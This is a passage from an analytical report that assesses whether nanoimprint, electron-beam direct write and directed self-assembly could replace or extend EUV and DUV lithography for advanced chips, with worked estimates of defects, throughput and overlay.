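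Koch and Patel put the life of a template at about 50 wafers. They say Canon claims more than ten times as many, but that customers trying the tool disagree. They do not name the customers behind the 50-wafer figure or say what those customers counted as worn out. Part of the gap may come from the wafers themselves. Canon's particle count covers only what the machine adds, whereas wafers in a working fab arrive with particles from earlier steps. In one run that Resnick and Choi describe, 61% of the defects came from the layer already on the wafer.

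Template damage by particles remains a problem. Engineers from the memory maker Kioxia and from Canon call it "a critical issue" in an abstract for SPIE's 2025 conference *Novel Patterning Technologies*. They found that stiffer particles do more damage and that a thicker film of resist under the template reduces the damage. But a thicker film also makes the later etching harder to control.

Even Canon's template life of 2,000 wafers is too long for large logic dies. If defects build up steadily, a template that ends its life at 0.1 defects per cm² averages 0.05, the top row of the table. To keep the average at 0.005, the fab would have to retire each template after about 200 wafers, and random defects would reduce the yield further.

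Replacing templates often would be affordable if copies were cheap and quick to check. Huawei's target of 1.6 million dies would require 100,000 wafers at a 20% yield, as calculated earlier. With 20 imprinted layers, that would take 10,000 templates if each lasted for 200 wafers, or 40,000 if each lasted for 50. At its target speed of four templates an hour, one of Canon's copying machines could make 10,000 templates in about 2,500 hours of running time. Making 40,000 would take 10,000 hours, a little more than a year.

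Inspecting templates is harder. According to Resnick, electron-beam tools can detect the defects but are too slow, while optical tools are reasonably fast but lack the resolution. Koch and Patel say that inspecting a template takes about as long as the template lasts in use, so each imprint station would need its own inspection tool, and one modern fab would need roughly as many of these tools as the world produces in a year. They suggest inspecting the master and only a sample of the copies as a practical solution. The fab would then discover some bad templates only after printing wafers with them. Defect repair has worked on a 32 nm pattern but remains largely untested on finer ones.

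### Speed and cost

The FPA-1200NZ2C has up to four stations that work in parallel. In 2018, Hamaya and colleagues reported 90 wafers an hour from four stations. Koch and Patel put the maximum at 25 per station, or 100 in total. They quote 220 for an EUV scanner and 330 for an immersion scanner.

Imprint is not slow compared with multipatterning. An immersion scanner that can expose 300 wafers an hour finishes only 75 an hour when a layer needs four exposures. Imprinting 20 layers on each of 100,000 wafers a year would take about 18 stations running at half their maximum speed, which five four-station machines could provide.

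Speed conflicts with defect control. The resist needs about a second to fill the template, and a shorter wait leaves more hollows unfilled. According to an SPIE conference abstract from Fujifilm, which makes resists, additives that help the template come away cleanly also slow the spread of the resist. Canon is trying a resist thinned with solvent, which spreads faster before the template touches it.

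Koch and Patel accept much of Canon's economic case. They estimate that a four-station machine costs about a tenth as much as an EUV scanner, or about a quarter as much per wafer because it is slower. Canon claims the machine uses 90% less power. These comparisons leave out the templates, though, and a fab that replaced them every 50 wafers could lose much of the saving.

### Trials in logic

In September 2024 Canon shipped an FPA-1200NZ2C to the Texas Institute for Electronics, a consortium backed by the University of Texas at Austin. Canon (2024) said the institute would use it for research and prototypes, so the sale does not show that the tool is ready for production.

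Canon has also tested imprint on parts of the logic process. *Nanoimprint lithography performance and applications* (Yamakawa, Ifuku and colleagues, 2024) discusses using it for wiring and cut layers. Resnick also includes a cut-layer demonstration in the slides and thanks Intel and DNP for some of the data.

The most ambitious trial involves dual damascene, the usual way of making copper wiring. A fab etches a trench for the wire and a hole down to the level below, then fills both with copper at once. A scanner needs separate exposures for the trench and the hole, but a template with two depths can shape both in one imprint. This could save steps even where DUV already has enough resolution. Canon and the equipment maker Tokyo Electron reported at the 2025 SPIE conference that they had extended their work to the entire dual damascene flow, aiming to use it for advanced logic. But nobody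 has announced a working processor with imprinted critical layers.

DNP plans to mass-produce its 10 nm template in 2027 and is offering it to logic makers that lack EUV. Reports call it a "1.4 nm" template, after the process generation DNP intends it for. Tom's Hardware's *New 1.4nm nanoimprint lithography template could reduce the need for EUV steps* says that no chip foundry has committed to imprint for volume production, and that the most likely uses are contact layers and other less demanding steps. 虎嗅网 reports that DNP aims for 4 billion yen of imprint revenue in the 2030 financial year, a fraction of the price of one EUV scanner.

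Memory makers have tested the machine more thoroughly. Koch and Patel quote a memory maker's conference presentation, which states that "defects are the biggest weakness for nanoimprint", and conclude that imprint is not ready for advanced chips. They also doubt that a solution to the template-life problem is in sight. Canon's engineers agree that defects are the main difficulty, and Resnick writes that defectivity will determine how imprint is used in production. The two sides disagree about how fast defectivity can improve. Canon's reduction to 0.03 defects per cm² is real progress on random defects, but it does not address template life.

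Canon no longer relies on imprint alone for finer patterns. Koch and Patel described imprint as the only technology on its roadmap beyond older scanners that use 248 nm light. In November 2026, Canon announced its first new 193 nm scanner in 24 years, according to *时隔24年，佳能再次推出ArF干式半导体光刻机新产品* (辛, 2026). The scanner works without immersion, so it does not compete with ASML's best DUV machines.

Imprint might still be useful under sanctions despite its lack of commercial orders. Thomas Uhrmann of EV Group, an Austrian maker of imprint equipment, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Nanoimprint Finally Finds Its Footing* that fabs with plenty of standard lithography capacity will keep using it. A chipmaker that cannot buy EUV has a stronger reason to switch, but it would still face the same defects. Without Canon and DNP, it would also need its own machines and templates.

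### Prinano

Prinano, based in Hangzhou, is the Chinese company closest to offering such a machine. In August 2025 it said it had delivered China's first semiconductor imprint system to a domestic customer. This machine, the PL-SR, imprints a wafer field by field, as Canon's does.

In June 2026 Prinano announced that a second model, the PL-AS, had gone into use at Shenzhen Litra Technology, which makes photonic chips. Liu (2026), in *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV*, reports Prinano's claim that the two firms had validated mass production on 200 mm wafers at a tenth of the cost of DUV. 虎嗅网 presents the delivery as proof that imprint can replace DUV on a production line. Neither article gives the machine's yield or overlay.

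Photonic chips guide light through channels that are usually hundreds of nanometres wide. 虎嗅网 says that such devices normally have fewer than ten patterned layers, and sometimes only three or four, so alignment errors have less chance to accumulate. The chips can also be small. A 0.25 cm² die with four imprinted layers would have a 61% yield even at 0.5 defects per cm² per layer. A 6 cm² processor with 20 layers would need a defect density 100 times lower, 0.005, to reach 55%.

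The Litra order is therefore good evidence that a Chinese firm can build and sell an imprint machine for simple chips, but weak evidence that it can build one for AI processors. The PL-SR is more relevant to logic, but Koch and Patel consider Prinano much less mature than Canon. Even if Prinano matched Canon's published results, a processor with 20 imprinted layers would yield too few working dies for more than small strategic production. SMIC already produces more than that with DUV multipatterning.

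## Can electron beams write chips fast enough?

An electron-beam writer avoids nanoimprint's worst problem, because nothing touches the wafer and there is no template to wear out. The machine draws the pattern directly on the resist from a computer file, a method called direct write, so it needs no mask. Electron beams can also draw finer lines than any scanner. LaPedus's *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool* mentions a commercial machine with a resolution below 5 nm. Electron-beam writers have existed for decades, but they are too slow for mass production.

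In a typical electron-beam writer, a high voltage accelerates electrons down a column, and electric or magnetic lenses focus them to a spot a few nanometres wide. Deflectors steer the spot across the resist. The machine switches the beam off by bending it into a metal stop. The deflectors can reach only a small area, so a stage moves the wafer to expose each new area. The electrons change the resist as light does in a scanner, and developing and etching then proceed as usual.

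### The writing time

A resist needs a certain amount of electric charge per unit area, called the dose. The beam current is the charge that arrives each second. So

writing time = dose × written area / beam current

A 300 mm wafer has an area of 707 cm². Suppose that the pattern covers half of it and that the resist needs 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre (µC/cm²). The layer then needs 353 cm² × 100 µC/cm² = 35,300 µC of charge. A current of 1 microampere (µA) delivers 1 µC a second, so writing the layer on one wafer would take 35,300 seconds, or nearly 10 hours. Writing it on ten wafers an hour would require a current of 98 µA.

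| Beam current | Time for one half-written layer |
|---|---|
| 1 nA | 13 months |
| 20 nA | 20 days |
| 1 µA | 9.8 hours |
| 98 µA | 6 minutes |
| 980 µA | 36 seconds |

The currents in the first two rows are typical of laboratories. *Dispersive Microwave Sensing for Quantum Computing with Floating Electrons* (2026) reports using about 1 nA to make a small quantum device, and *Multilayer Q-BIC-like Optical Filters with High Throughput Direct-Write Multilayer Lithography* (2026) reports using 20 nA to make optical filters. They are enough for patterns much smaller than a wafer.

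The formula gives a minimum because it leaves out the time for loading, aligning and moving the wafer. It also assumes that the beam goes only where it has to expose the wafer. Many fast designs instead sweep their beams over the whole wafer and switch them on and off, so the blank half takes as long as the written half. At 100 wafers an hour, such a machine needs about 2 milliamperes (mA) instead of 1. *Electron multibeam technology for mask and wafer writing* (Platzgummer, Klein and Loeschner, 2013) gives a similar requirement of more than 2 mA.

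### Blur and noise

A stronger beam would write faster, but electrons repel one another, so packing more of them into a beam spreads the spot. Han, McCord and colleagues (1998) simulated this effect at a resolution of 100 nm in *Performance limitations from Coulomb interaction in maskless parallel electron-beam lithography systems*, and warned that the currents required for high throughput could destroy the image. For a resolution of 45 nm, Slot, Wieland and colleagues (2008), in *MAPPER*, give a typical maximum of 0.2 µA per beam. At that current, the layer with half its area written would take two days.

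A higher voltage reduces the blur, because faster electrons have less time to push each other apart, but it also heats the wafer more. Slot and colleagues calculate that a current of 150 µA deposits 15 watts at 100,000 volts and only 0.75 watts at 5,000 volts. Silicon expands as it warms, and a field 26 mm wide grows by nearly 70 nm per degree, far more than the overlay error that the tightest layers can tolerate.

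The other way to save time is to lower the dose with a more sensitive resist. Electrons arrive at random, so if a small area should receive N electrons, the actual number typically varies by about √N. This variation, called shot noise, makes lines rough because the edge of a line shifts where too few electrons arrive. A more sensitive resist makes shot noise worse because it needs fewer electrons, and √N is a larger fraction of N when N is small.

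Slot and colleagues wanted to keep the variation within 5%, at three standard deviations. That takes about 4,000 electrons for each smallest feature, or a dose of 30 µC/cm² for a 45 nm square. A 16 nm square, about as wide as SMIC's tightest wires, has an eighth of the area, so it needs about 250 µC/cm² to receive the same number of electrons. Platzgummer and colleagues concluded from simulations of 30 nm lines that mask makers would need 100 µC/cm² to get smooth enough edges.

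The dose of 100 µC/cm² in the calculation above is therefore optimistic for the layers that would otherwise need EUV. At 250 µC/cm², writing ten wafers an hour would require a current of nearly 250 µA. Finer features make both problems worse because they need more electrons per unit area and tolerate less blur.

### Many beams

Repulsion is a limit mainly where electrons crowd together, so designers spread the current over many beams. IMS Nanofabrication in Vienna, where Platzgummer and colleagues worked, built a column that splits one broad beam into 262,144 narrow ones. The electrons pass through a plate with 512 × 512 holes, and a tiny electrode at each hole can deflect its beam into a stop. Lenses then shrink the array by a factor of 200, to a square 82 micrometres wide. The prototype printed lines at a half-pitch of 24 nm.

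The production version of this column was to carry 1 µA. That is enough for writing masks, where ten hours per mask is acceptable, and IMS concentrated on that market. To reach 100 wafers an hour, Platzgummer and colleagues wrote, designers would have to shrink the columns until 50 to 100 fitted above one wafer, giving about 200 µA, and then combine 10 to 20 such machines. A rival design from KLA-Tencor, a US equipment maker, would have used 36 columns to expose six wafers at once. In 2013 all the competing groups were still trying to get a single column to work at 1 to 4 µA.

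Using many beams also brings back a form of repeating defect. If each beam always writes the same strip of a field, a dead beam leaves that strip blank in every field. Slot and colleagues planned to scan each wafer twice so that a working beam could write the strip a dead one missed, which doubles the current needed for a given speed. IMS's column overlaps its exposures up to 16 times and can tolerate up to 100 scattered dead beams.

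Without a mask, the machine must also receive the pattern as data and switch every beam at the right moment for each field. To place edges accurately, Slot and colleagues divided each 45 nm feature into 20 × 20 pixels of 2.25 nm. One 26 × 33 mm field then has 170 trillion pixels. At 15 wafers an hour, with two scans, the machine has 1.7 seconds for each field, so it must process 100 trillion pixels a second.

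*Lossless Layout Image Compression Algorithms for Electron-Beam Direct-Write Lithography* (2015) cites a similar estimate of 48.7 trillion bits a second to write one wafer a minute for a 22 nm process. Compression reduces the data sent to the machine, but electronics next to the beams must still unpack it at full speed. Smaller pixels increase the load, because halving their width quadruples their number.

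### MAPPER

MAPPER Lithography, a spin-off from Delft University of Technology founded in 2000, made the most ambitious attempt to build such a machine for wafers. Its design split the electrons from one source into 13,000 beams, each with its own miniature lenses. The beams never crossed at a single point, where repulsion between electrons is usually worst. They formed a band 26 mm wide, the width of a scanner's field, and each swept back and forth over a strip 2 micrometres wide as the wafer moved beneath it. Optical fibres carried the pattern to the machine, where a pulse of light on a detector switched each beam on.

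In 2007 MAPPER tested the idea with 110 beams. Slot and colleagues report that 99 reached the sample and 72 printed clear lines at a half-pitch of 45 nm. Most of the rest were out of focus because they lay at the edge of the array. In a second test, the average line width differed little from beam to beam, but widths within each beam's pattern varied by 7 nm, compared with a target of less than 4 nm. This was probably because the spots were 45 nm across instead of the planned 31 nm.

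MAPPER later installed its first product, the FLX-1200, at CEA-Leti, a French research institute in Grenoble. *Performance validation of Mapper's FLX-1200* (Wieland, Pradelles and colleagues, 2019) describes a machine with 65,000 beams that could process one wafer an hour. The full design had room for 649,740 beams, so a complete version might have reached about ten wafers an hour if the other 90% of the beams had worked equally well and data had reached them fast enough.

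Even that would not have replaced EUV. The FLX-1200 could make patterns for the 28 nm generation, which a DUV immersion scanner can print in one exposure at around 300 wafers an hour. Test lines 60 nm wide varied in width by 8 nm, or 13%. Matching SMIC's tightest wires would have required much smaller beam spots and, by MAPPER's rule for shot noise, about eight times the dose. At the same current, the higher dose would have cut output from one wafer an hour to one every eight hours.

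MAPPER ran out of money before it could go further. It had about 270 employees and had received €21.4 million in state support in 2010, according to Computable, a Dutch trade publication. A court declared it bankrupt on 28 December 2018, after almost 20 years without a production-grade tool, according to Habr. A month later, ASML (2019) announced it was buying MAPPER's intellectual property and would offer jobs to the company's research and assembly staff.

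Fast direct write may still be possible despite MAPPER's failure, since the company met no physical barrier to adding beams. A state could fund such work for longer than private investors would, but it would have to make several hundred thousand beams work together and then improve their resolution, which MAPPER never managed.

### Machines on sale today

Multibeam, a Californian firm, sells a simpler multi-beam machine for wafers. Its new model, the MBX, has about 18 small columns, each with one beam, which write different parts of the wafer at the same time. LaPedus reports that the MBX has a resolution of 30 nm or below, compared with 80 nm for the previous model, and is ten times as productive as single-beam tools. The columns use a low voltage so that more of each electron's energy goes into the resist and less into heating the wafer.

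On its *MBX-300* page, Multibeam promises "production-relevant throughput levels" but gives no number of wafers per hour. As a rough estimate, eighteen beams at the limit of 0.2 µA each would carry 3.6 µA and write the half-covered layer in just under three hours. Writing 30 nm features would probably take longer, because finer resolution requires a lower current.

Multibeam aims the MBX mainly at advanced packaging (joining several chips into one unit), photonics, quantum devices and chips made from materials other than silicon, and does not present it as a substitute for EUV. Multibeam's president, Ken Macwilliams, told LaPedus that these uses "do not need EUV". National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan has ordered an MBX for research and training, with delivery planned for 2027.

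China has its own single-beam writer. In August 2025 Zhejiang University announced that its Xizhi machine had entered application testing. EHangzhou's *China unveils first homegrown electron beam lithography machine* (2025) gives an accuracy of 0.6 nm and a line width of 8 nm. *EBL system marks leap in quantum technology* (Chen, 2025) describes it as an already commercially available 100,000-volt system.

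Wccftech's *China Reportedly Develops Lithography Machine, Not Comparable to ASML's High‑NA EUV* likens the 0.6 nm figure to the precision of ASML's newest EUV scanners. That figure appears to describe how accurately Xizhi can place its beam, and the comparison leaves out overlay across dozens of layers. The 8 nm line width is closer to a measure of resolution, and it matches the finest lines ASML's newest scanners can print. However, an isolated 8 nm line is easier to write than a dense set, because electrons scattered from each line partly expose its neighbours.

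The university's headline figures do not include the beam current, the dose or wafers per hour. Wccftech says writing point by point can take hours. With a beam current of 20 nA and a dose of 100 µC/cm², writing half the area of one field would take about six hours, and a whole wafer at the same coverage would take about 20 days. So "hours" probably refers to a small pattern.

Xizhi matters mainly for research. TrendForce describes it as well suited to the early stages of chip development, when designers repeatedly test and correct a circuit. TrendForce also reports that export controls had prevented leading Chinese institutes from buying such machines, and that several are now discussing purchases.

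### Helium atoms instead of electrons

Lace Lithography, a Norwegian start-up, wants to form patterns with helium atoms, which have no electric charge and so do not repel each other as electrons do. The atoms also behave as waves, and can have a very short wavelength with little kinetic energy. At a wavelength of 0.1 nm, a helium atom has a kinetic energy of about 0.02 electronvolts, while a photon has an energy of 12,400 electronvolts. The atoms' kinetic energy is too low to expose the resist, so they are in an excited ("metastable") state and release their stored energy when they hit the surface.

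Lace's method sends atoms through a mask, so it is not direct write. In *Nanometer resolution mask lithography with matter waves*, Nesse, Simonsen and Holst (2018) worked out how such a mask could produce any desired pattern. The mask is a solid sheet with many tiny openings. Waves from the openings overlap, reinforcing each other where atoms should land and cancelling elsewhere, as in a hologram. Their calculations suggest that a mask close to the wafer could achieve nanometre resolution with an existing type of helium source. Bodil Holst, one of the three, is now Lace's chief executive.

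Experiments have been simpler. *Atom binary holography at a finite distance* (2022) describes early work that patterned resist with argon atoms, and a later test that sent neon atoms through a mask with holes of a single size. Lace claims much more. The Next Web's *Lace raises $40M to replace chip-making light with helium atoms* (2026) reports that Lace's features could be up to ten times smaller than EUV allows, and eeNews Europe's *Lace Lithography uses atoms to go beyond EUVL* gives a feature size of 2 nm.

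Even with fine resolution, the method could still be slow, because atoms, like electrons, arrive at random and so produce shot noise. If one atom exposed as much resist as one electron, the half-covered layer would need about 200 quadrillion atoms, and ten wafers an hour would take 600 trillion a second. The mask would have to let enough atoms through while its tiny openings stayed clean and intact.

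According to CORDIS, the European Union's research database, Lace's technology is at the proof-of-concept stage, with a prototype planned and market entry by 2031. In March 2026 Lace raised about €40 million to move from experimental set-ups to industrial systems (van Gerven, 2026, *Lace snags €40M for beyond-EUV litho*). The technology is therefore much further from production than electron beams.

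### Where direct write fits

Electron beams are best suited to making prototypes. At a beam current of 20 nA, writing one layer of a 6 cm² die takes about four hours if the pattern covers half the area, so a laboratory machine could write 20 dense layers of a single AI processor in three and a half days. The designers could then change the circuit without paying for new masks. The processor would be a working demonstration if the other layers were also made successfully and all the layers were aligned correctly.

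Small production runs are possible if each chip is valuable enough. At a 20% yield, making 10,000 working large AI dies takes about 600 wafers. Writing 20 layers on each wafer would take a machine as fast as the FLX-1200 about 16 months, but the machine would need far better resolution than MAPPER achieved. Supplying data centres would take many times more capacity.

Unlike a mask, direct write can also give every chip a different pattern. SkyWater, a US chip manufacturer, has acquired a Multibeam machine partly to give chips secure identifiers that help expose counterfeits. *Skywater to install high volume e-beam machine* (2024) also mentions prototypes and unusually large dies, such as readout circuits for image sensors.

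The most promising way to use electron beams for AI processors is to make the dense lines with a scanner and spacers, then use the beam only to cut them. Platzgummer and colleagues cite Multibeam's argument that cuts cover only 5% of a wafer. If the beam jumped directly from one cut to the next, the writing time at 1 µA would fall from nearly ten hours to about one hour.

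## Can self-assembly, electron-beam cuts or imprint extend DUV multipatterning?

In complementary lithography, an electron beam only cuts lines and a DUV scanner does the rest of the layer. With spacers, DUV can already make regular lines at pitches down to about 18 nm. Turning those lines into a circuit is harder, because they must be cut in the right places and joined to other layers through vias (vertical connections). Dense cuts and vias need several masks per layer, and each mask adds its own placement error. A new method that made only the cuts and vias would not have to match EUV. A fab could try it on a single layer and go back to DUV if it failed.

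Combining one of these techniques with DUV multipatterning would save little scanner time. Removing one exposure from each of the 100,000 wafers that Huawei might need in 2026 would free one immersion scanner for about 15 days, and China has several hundred of these scanners. The combination is therefore most useful if it raises yield or allows finer patterns.

The earlier illustrative estimate for SMIC was 0.26 fatal defects per cm² over some 80 lithography steps, or about 0.01 per cm² for every three steps. A process that replaces three average steps therefore lowers yield if it adds more than about 0.01 fatal defects per cm². The limit should be somewhat looser for the densest layers, whose steps probably cause more defects than average.

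### How polymers form lines

Directed self-assembly (DSA) uses block copolymers, which are chains of two different polymers joined end to end. The usual one joins polystyrene (PS) to PMMA, the plastic in acrylic glass. Semiconductor Engineering's *Directed Self-Assembly Gets Another Look* compares the two polymers to oil and vinegar, because they separate when heated. But they are chemically bonded, so they can move only a few nanometres apart, and a film of the copolymer forms fine alternating stripes instead of two thick layers.

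The distance from one PS stripe to the next, called the natural period, depends on the length of the chains. In *High-resolution chemical patterns from negative tone resists*, Lee, Vargo and colleagues list a period of 38.2 nm for chains with a molar mass of 74,800 g/mol and 24.2 nm for chains of 34,000 g/mol. Blocks of about equal length form upright sheets, which look like lines from above. If one block is much shorter, it forms cylinders, which can become holes. A plasma then removes the PMMA, leaving the PS as a mask for etching.

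Shorter chains give finer lines, but if the chains are too short, the blocks stay mixed. In the standard theory, blocks of equal length separate only if χ × N is greater than about 10.5, where χ (chi) measures how strongly the blocks repel each other and N is the number of units in the chain. Lee and colleagues put the smallest period for PS and PMMA at 24 nm. Finer patterns need "high-χ" polymers, whose blocks repel more strongly. EMD Electronics, a materials supplier, told SPIE's 2025 conference that it had made some with periods as small as 12 nm.

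### Guiding the polymer

On an unpatterned surface, the stripes curve like the ridges of a fingerprint. Engineers straighten them with a coarser printed guide, which can be physical or chemical. A physical guide is a trench whose walls attract one of the blocks. The trench must be a whole number of stripe periods wide, and its walls take up space on the wafer.

Chemical guides are flatter and save that space, but they are harder to make. The *Review of Directed Self-Assembly Material, Processing, and Application in Advanced Lithography* (2025), from a memory research institute in Beijing, describes a common process:

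1. Coat the wafer with a layer of PS less than 10 nm thick. Print lines over it with a scanner and etch away the rest, leaving narrow PS stripes.
2. Fill the spaces between the stripes with a polymer that attracts neither block.
3. Coat the wafer with the block copolymer and heat it. The PS blocks settle on the PS stripes, and further lines form between them at the natural period.
4. Remove the PMMA and etch the pattern into the layer below.

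If the guide's pitch is three times the polymer's natural period, each printed stripe produces three lines. Imec, a Belgian research centre, used DUV immersion to print guides at an 84 nm pitch and got lines at a 28 nm pitch, according to R&D World's *World's first 300-mm self-assembly process line debuts*. The polymer also filled in a 200 nm gap in the guide, so the guide does not have to be perfect. In 2021 imec used a 90 nm DUV guide to make lines at an 18 nm pitch, and the assembly step took 60 seconds (Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec Demonstrates 18nm Pitch Line/Space Patterning* (2021)).

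DSA guided by DUV alone can therefore reach the pitches that AI-grade logic needs, including those of TSMC's 5 nm process. But spacers can reach the same pitches, also from a single exposure, so DSA would save no scanner time for plain lines. It would replace two rounds of spacers with a few coating, heating and etching steps.

Directed self-assembly (DSA) could space the lines more evenly, because their spacing depends on the polymer rather than on the width of the mandrels. SPIE's *Using directed self-assembly to manufacture field-effect transistor circuits* describes DSA lines as immune to the uneven gaps that spacers leave.

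### Fitting regular patterns to logic

A polymer with one natural period can make only one spacing. Hyo Seon Suh, who leads directed self-assembly research at imec, told Semiconductor Engineering that any structure made this way "must be periodic and simple". That suits memory, which repeats the same cell billions of times. Logic is much less regular, so its designers have to arrange the circuit around the patterns the polymer can form.

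Transistor fins are the easiest place to start, because a chipmaker normally makes a regular field of them and then removes the unwanted ones. At pitches below 30 nm, the edge of each cut has to fall between two neighbouring fins, which is close to the limit of what scanners can do. In SPIE's *Directed self-assembly patterning for forming fin field effect transistors*, IBM engineers built the cuts into the self-assembly guide pattern for fins at a 27 nm pitch, so that etching removed the unwanted fins without another exposure. At first, isolated lines came out about 12 nm wider than closely packed ones, but new etching recipes reduced the difference to 1.5 nm.

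IBM later tested complete transistors. *Directed self-assembly of block copolymers for 7 nanometre FinFET technology and beyond* reports that 7 nm-class transistors made with DSA had electrical performance comparable to that of conventionally patterned ones. This is the strongest evidence that any of these combinations can work for logic. But transistors on a test wafer can perform well even when defects are far too common for a large processor, which needs billions of working transistors.

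Vias are less regular than fins, so engineers print a small well wherever one or more vias should go. The polymer forms cylinders inside each well, and two cylinders can sit closer together than a scanner could print two holes, so the layer can be made with fewer masks. Doise, Bekaert and colleagues (2017), in *Via patterning in the 7-nm node using immersion lithography*, made a via layer from a real 7 nm logic design this way, on full 300 mm wafers. The polymer also corrected some of the scanner's errors. For single vias, local variation in edge position fell from 4.9 nm in the printed wells to 4.0 nm in the final holes.

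### Defects and placement

The *Review of Directed Self-Assembly Material, Processing, and Application in Advanced Lithography* puts current DSA defect densities at about 10 per cm², while the industry requires less than 1. It cites no measurement for the figure of 10, but Semiconductor Engineering also says defects are too common to meet the industry requirement.

Even 1 defect per cm² would be far too many for AI processors, since almost no 6 cm² dies would work if every defect were fatal. The same would be true at 10 defects per cm² if only one in ten were fatal. Fatal defects would have to fall by a factor of 100 to 1,000 to meet the standard of 0.01 per cm² for replacing three average steps.

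The most characteristic defect is a dislocation, where a line stops or joins its neighbour because the stripes have locked into the wrong arrangement. Heating can repair it, since the chains can still move, but etching cannot. The review reports that a good heating cycle removes over 90% of such defects, though they disappear more slowly in finer patterns. *Strategies for Increasing the Rate of Defect Annihilation in the Directed Self-Assembly* describes tests on 300 mm wafers with five lines for each printed one. The lines became well aligned within a practical time only when χ × N was low enough. But χ × N must also be high enough for the blocks to separate, which limits the range of values polymer makers can use.

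Imec detected no dislocations in its best 18 nm sample, but Silicon Semiconductor describes proper defect inspection as a later step. One electron-microscope image covers about 100 square micrometres, according to the review, so at 0.01 defects per cm², an engineer would need about 100 million images on average to find one defect. Optical tools are much faster, but the two polymers look so similar that defects show up clearly only after etching, when it is too late to strip the film and start again.

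The review also gives placement errors for regular arrays of holes:

| Pattern | Guide | Placement error |
|---|---|---|
| Holes at a 50 nm pitch (Tokyo Electron, 2025) | Holes at a 150 nm pitch | 3.2 nm |
| Contact holes, PS and PMMA | EUV | 3.1 nm |
| Contact holes, high-χ polymer | EUV | 2.2 nm |

The scanner's overlay error adds to these figures. If the two errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so 3.2 nm from the polymer and 2.5 nm from the scanner make about 4.1 nm. Cuts in SMIC's wires, which have a 32.5 nm pitch, have a margin of about 8 nm on either side, which leaves some room for errors in feature size. At a 20 nm pitch the margin is 5 nm, and the combined error uses up most of it.

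### Why the latest work uses EUV

Most recent research on directed self-assembly (DSA) tries to improve patterns that EUV has already printed. EUV exposes resist with relatively few photons, so shot noise leaves the lines rough. A chipmaker can smooth them with more light, but this slows the scanner. SemiAnalysis' *Intel's 14A Magic Bullet* explains that finer lines need exponentially higher doses, and presents DSA as a way for Intel to avoid those doses.

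In Intel's tests at a 24 nm pitch, DSA reduced the variation in line width from 2.7 nm to 1.4 nm, according to the review. Intel has also combined DSA with spacers. *Modeling Edge Placement Error Performance of EUV and DSA Multipatterning Processes* (Mack, Singh and Gstrein, 2024) describes printing lines at a 36 nm pitch with EUV, cleaning them up with DSA, and then halving the pitch to 18 nm. An Intel spokesperson told Semiconductor Engineering that metal lines made at this pitch had "robust electrical performance".

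These results are weak evidence of what China could do without EUV. An EUV-printed guide has a stripe beneath every line, whereas a 90 nm DUV guide leaves four out of five lines at an 18 nm pitch without one, giving the polymer more chances to form defects. Van Bel, Verstraete and colleagues (2024), in *Rectification of extreme ultraviolet lithography patterns by directed self-assembly*, studied EUV lines at a 28 nm pitch and found that dislocations were not a major concern, because the polymer settled quickly. Most of the defects were clusters and bridges between lines. DUV-guided lines may not do as well.

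The research still helps DUV users indirectly, because both approaches need better polymers and cleaner processing. But imec's polymers came from German, American and Japanese firms, and China would need its own supply if it lost access to them.

SMIC's best use of DSA would probably be for vias, where it could save masks as well as processing steps. DSA is easier to introduce than electron beams or imprint because it needs no new exposure machine. The review mentions one production-grade use, in a Sony image sensor, but nobody has announced a working AI processor with DSA layers.

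### Cutting lines with an electron beam

Electron beams can place cuts anywhere, so the design doesn't have to be regular. Cuts cover only about 5% of a wafer, so writing them takes about 59 minutes with a 1 µA beam at the earlier dose of 100 µC/cm².

Suppose electron beams replace four DUV cut masks on one layer. A scanner that exposes 300 wafers an hour finishes 75 an hour with four masks, so the beams would need a total current of about 74 µA to keep up. If each electron-beam machine cuts one layer of one wafer an hour, cutting five layers on each of Huawei's 100,000 wafers in a year would take 500,000 machine-hours, or about 57 machines running nonstop. Making the same cuts with DUV masks would take 2 million exposures, fewer than one scanner could theoretically make in a year.

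Even one wafer an hour is hard to achieve, because the beam would have to jump straight from one cut to the next. If each cut measures 20 by 40 nm, a wafer has more than 4 trillion of them. At one wafer an hour, a single 1 µA beam would have 0.8 nanoseconds for each cut, including the jump.

Machines with many beams have more time per cut, but most of them sweep the whole wafer, including the blank space, no matter how few cuts it needs. At a current of 1 µA, this takes nearly 20 hours.

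Multibeam's 18 or so separate columns avoid this. At the optimistic limit of 0.2 µA per beam, exposing the cuts would take about 16 minutes. If each beam also needed 10 nanoseconds to jump and settle each time, the jumps would add 41 minutes, for a total of just under an hour. A higher dose of 250 µC/cm², which may be needed to limit shot noise in 16 nm features, would raise the total to about 80 minutes.

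So the reason to use electron-beam cuts would have to be accuracy. Drawing all of a layer's cuts in one pass avoids misalignment between successive cut masks and eliminates several rounds of coating and etching. In the example above, this also saves 20 masks, which matters most for a chip made in small numbers. One machine could make the cuts for five layers on the 600 wafers of a small military order in about four months.

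For now, electron-beam cutting is further from use than DSA. Nobody has announced working logic wafers with critical layers cut this way. In SPIE's *Novel Patterning Technologies 2026*, the electron-beam papers are mainly about machines that write masks, and no title mentions cutting lines for logic.

### Matching two kinds of machine

An electron-beam or imprint tool has to place its pattern on lines that a scanner printed. Because different machines pattern the two layers (mix-and-match overlay), constant distortions do not cancel out as they do when one machine patterns both.

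Suppose each machine has a constant distortion of 2 nm and a random error of 1.5 nm, all independent. If one machine prints both layers, its constant distortion cancels out, and the layers are misaligned by √(1.5² + 1.5²), or 2.1 nm. If two different machines print them, the distortions remain, and the misalignment is √(1.5² + 1.5² + 2² + 2²), or 3.5 nm, which is two-thirds larger.

Engineers can measure the constant distortion and correct for much of it. This should be easiest for electron beams, because the pattern is a computer file and software can shift each cut to match the lines below. The machine still has to measure each wafer accurately, and heating during writing can move the pattern again. Imprint tools instead have to squeeze or heat the template and wafer into shape. DSA largely avoids the problem, since the same type of scanner can print both the guide and the neighbouring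 layers.

### Imprinting a few layers

Using imprint for only one or two layers limits the number of defects it can add. But Canon's highest measured defect density is 0.03 per cm², and an imprinted layer that replaces three average steps would have to stay at 0.01 per cm² to add no more defects than those steps. The extra defects on each imprinted layer would ruin about 11% of otherwise good 6 cm² dies, even before any damage to the template.

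Overlay error limits which layers are worth imprinting. Canon's average mix-and-match error of 2.4 nm is barely acceptable at SMIC's 32.5 nm wire pitch. Layers with a pitch of 80 nm could tolerate 6–8 nm by the same rule, but they have less need for imprint because a single DUV exposure can already print lines that coarse.

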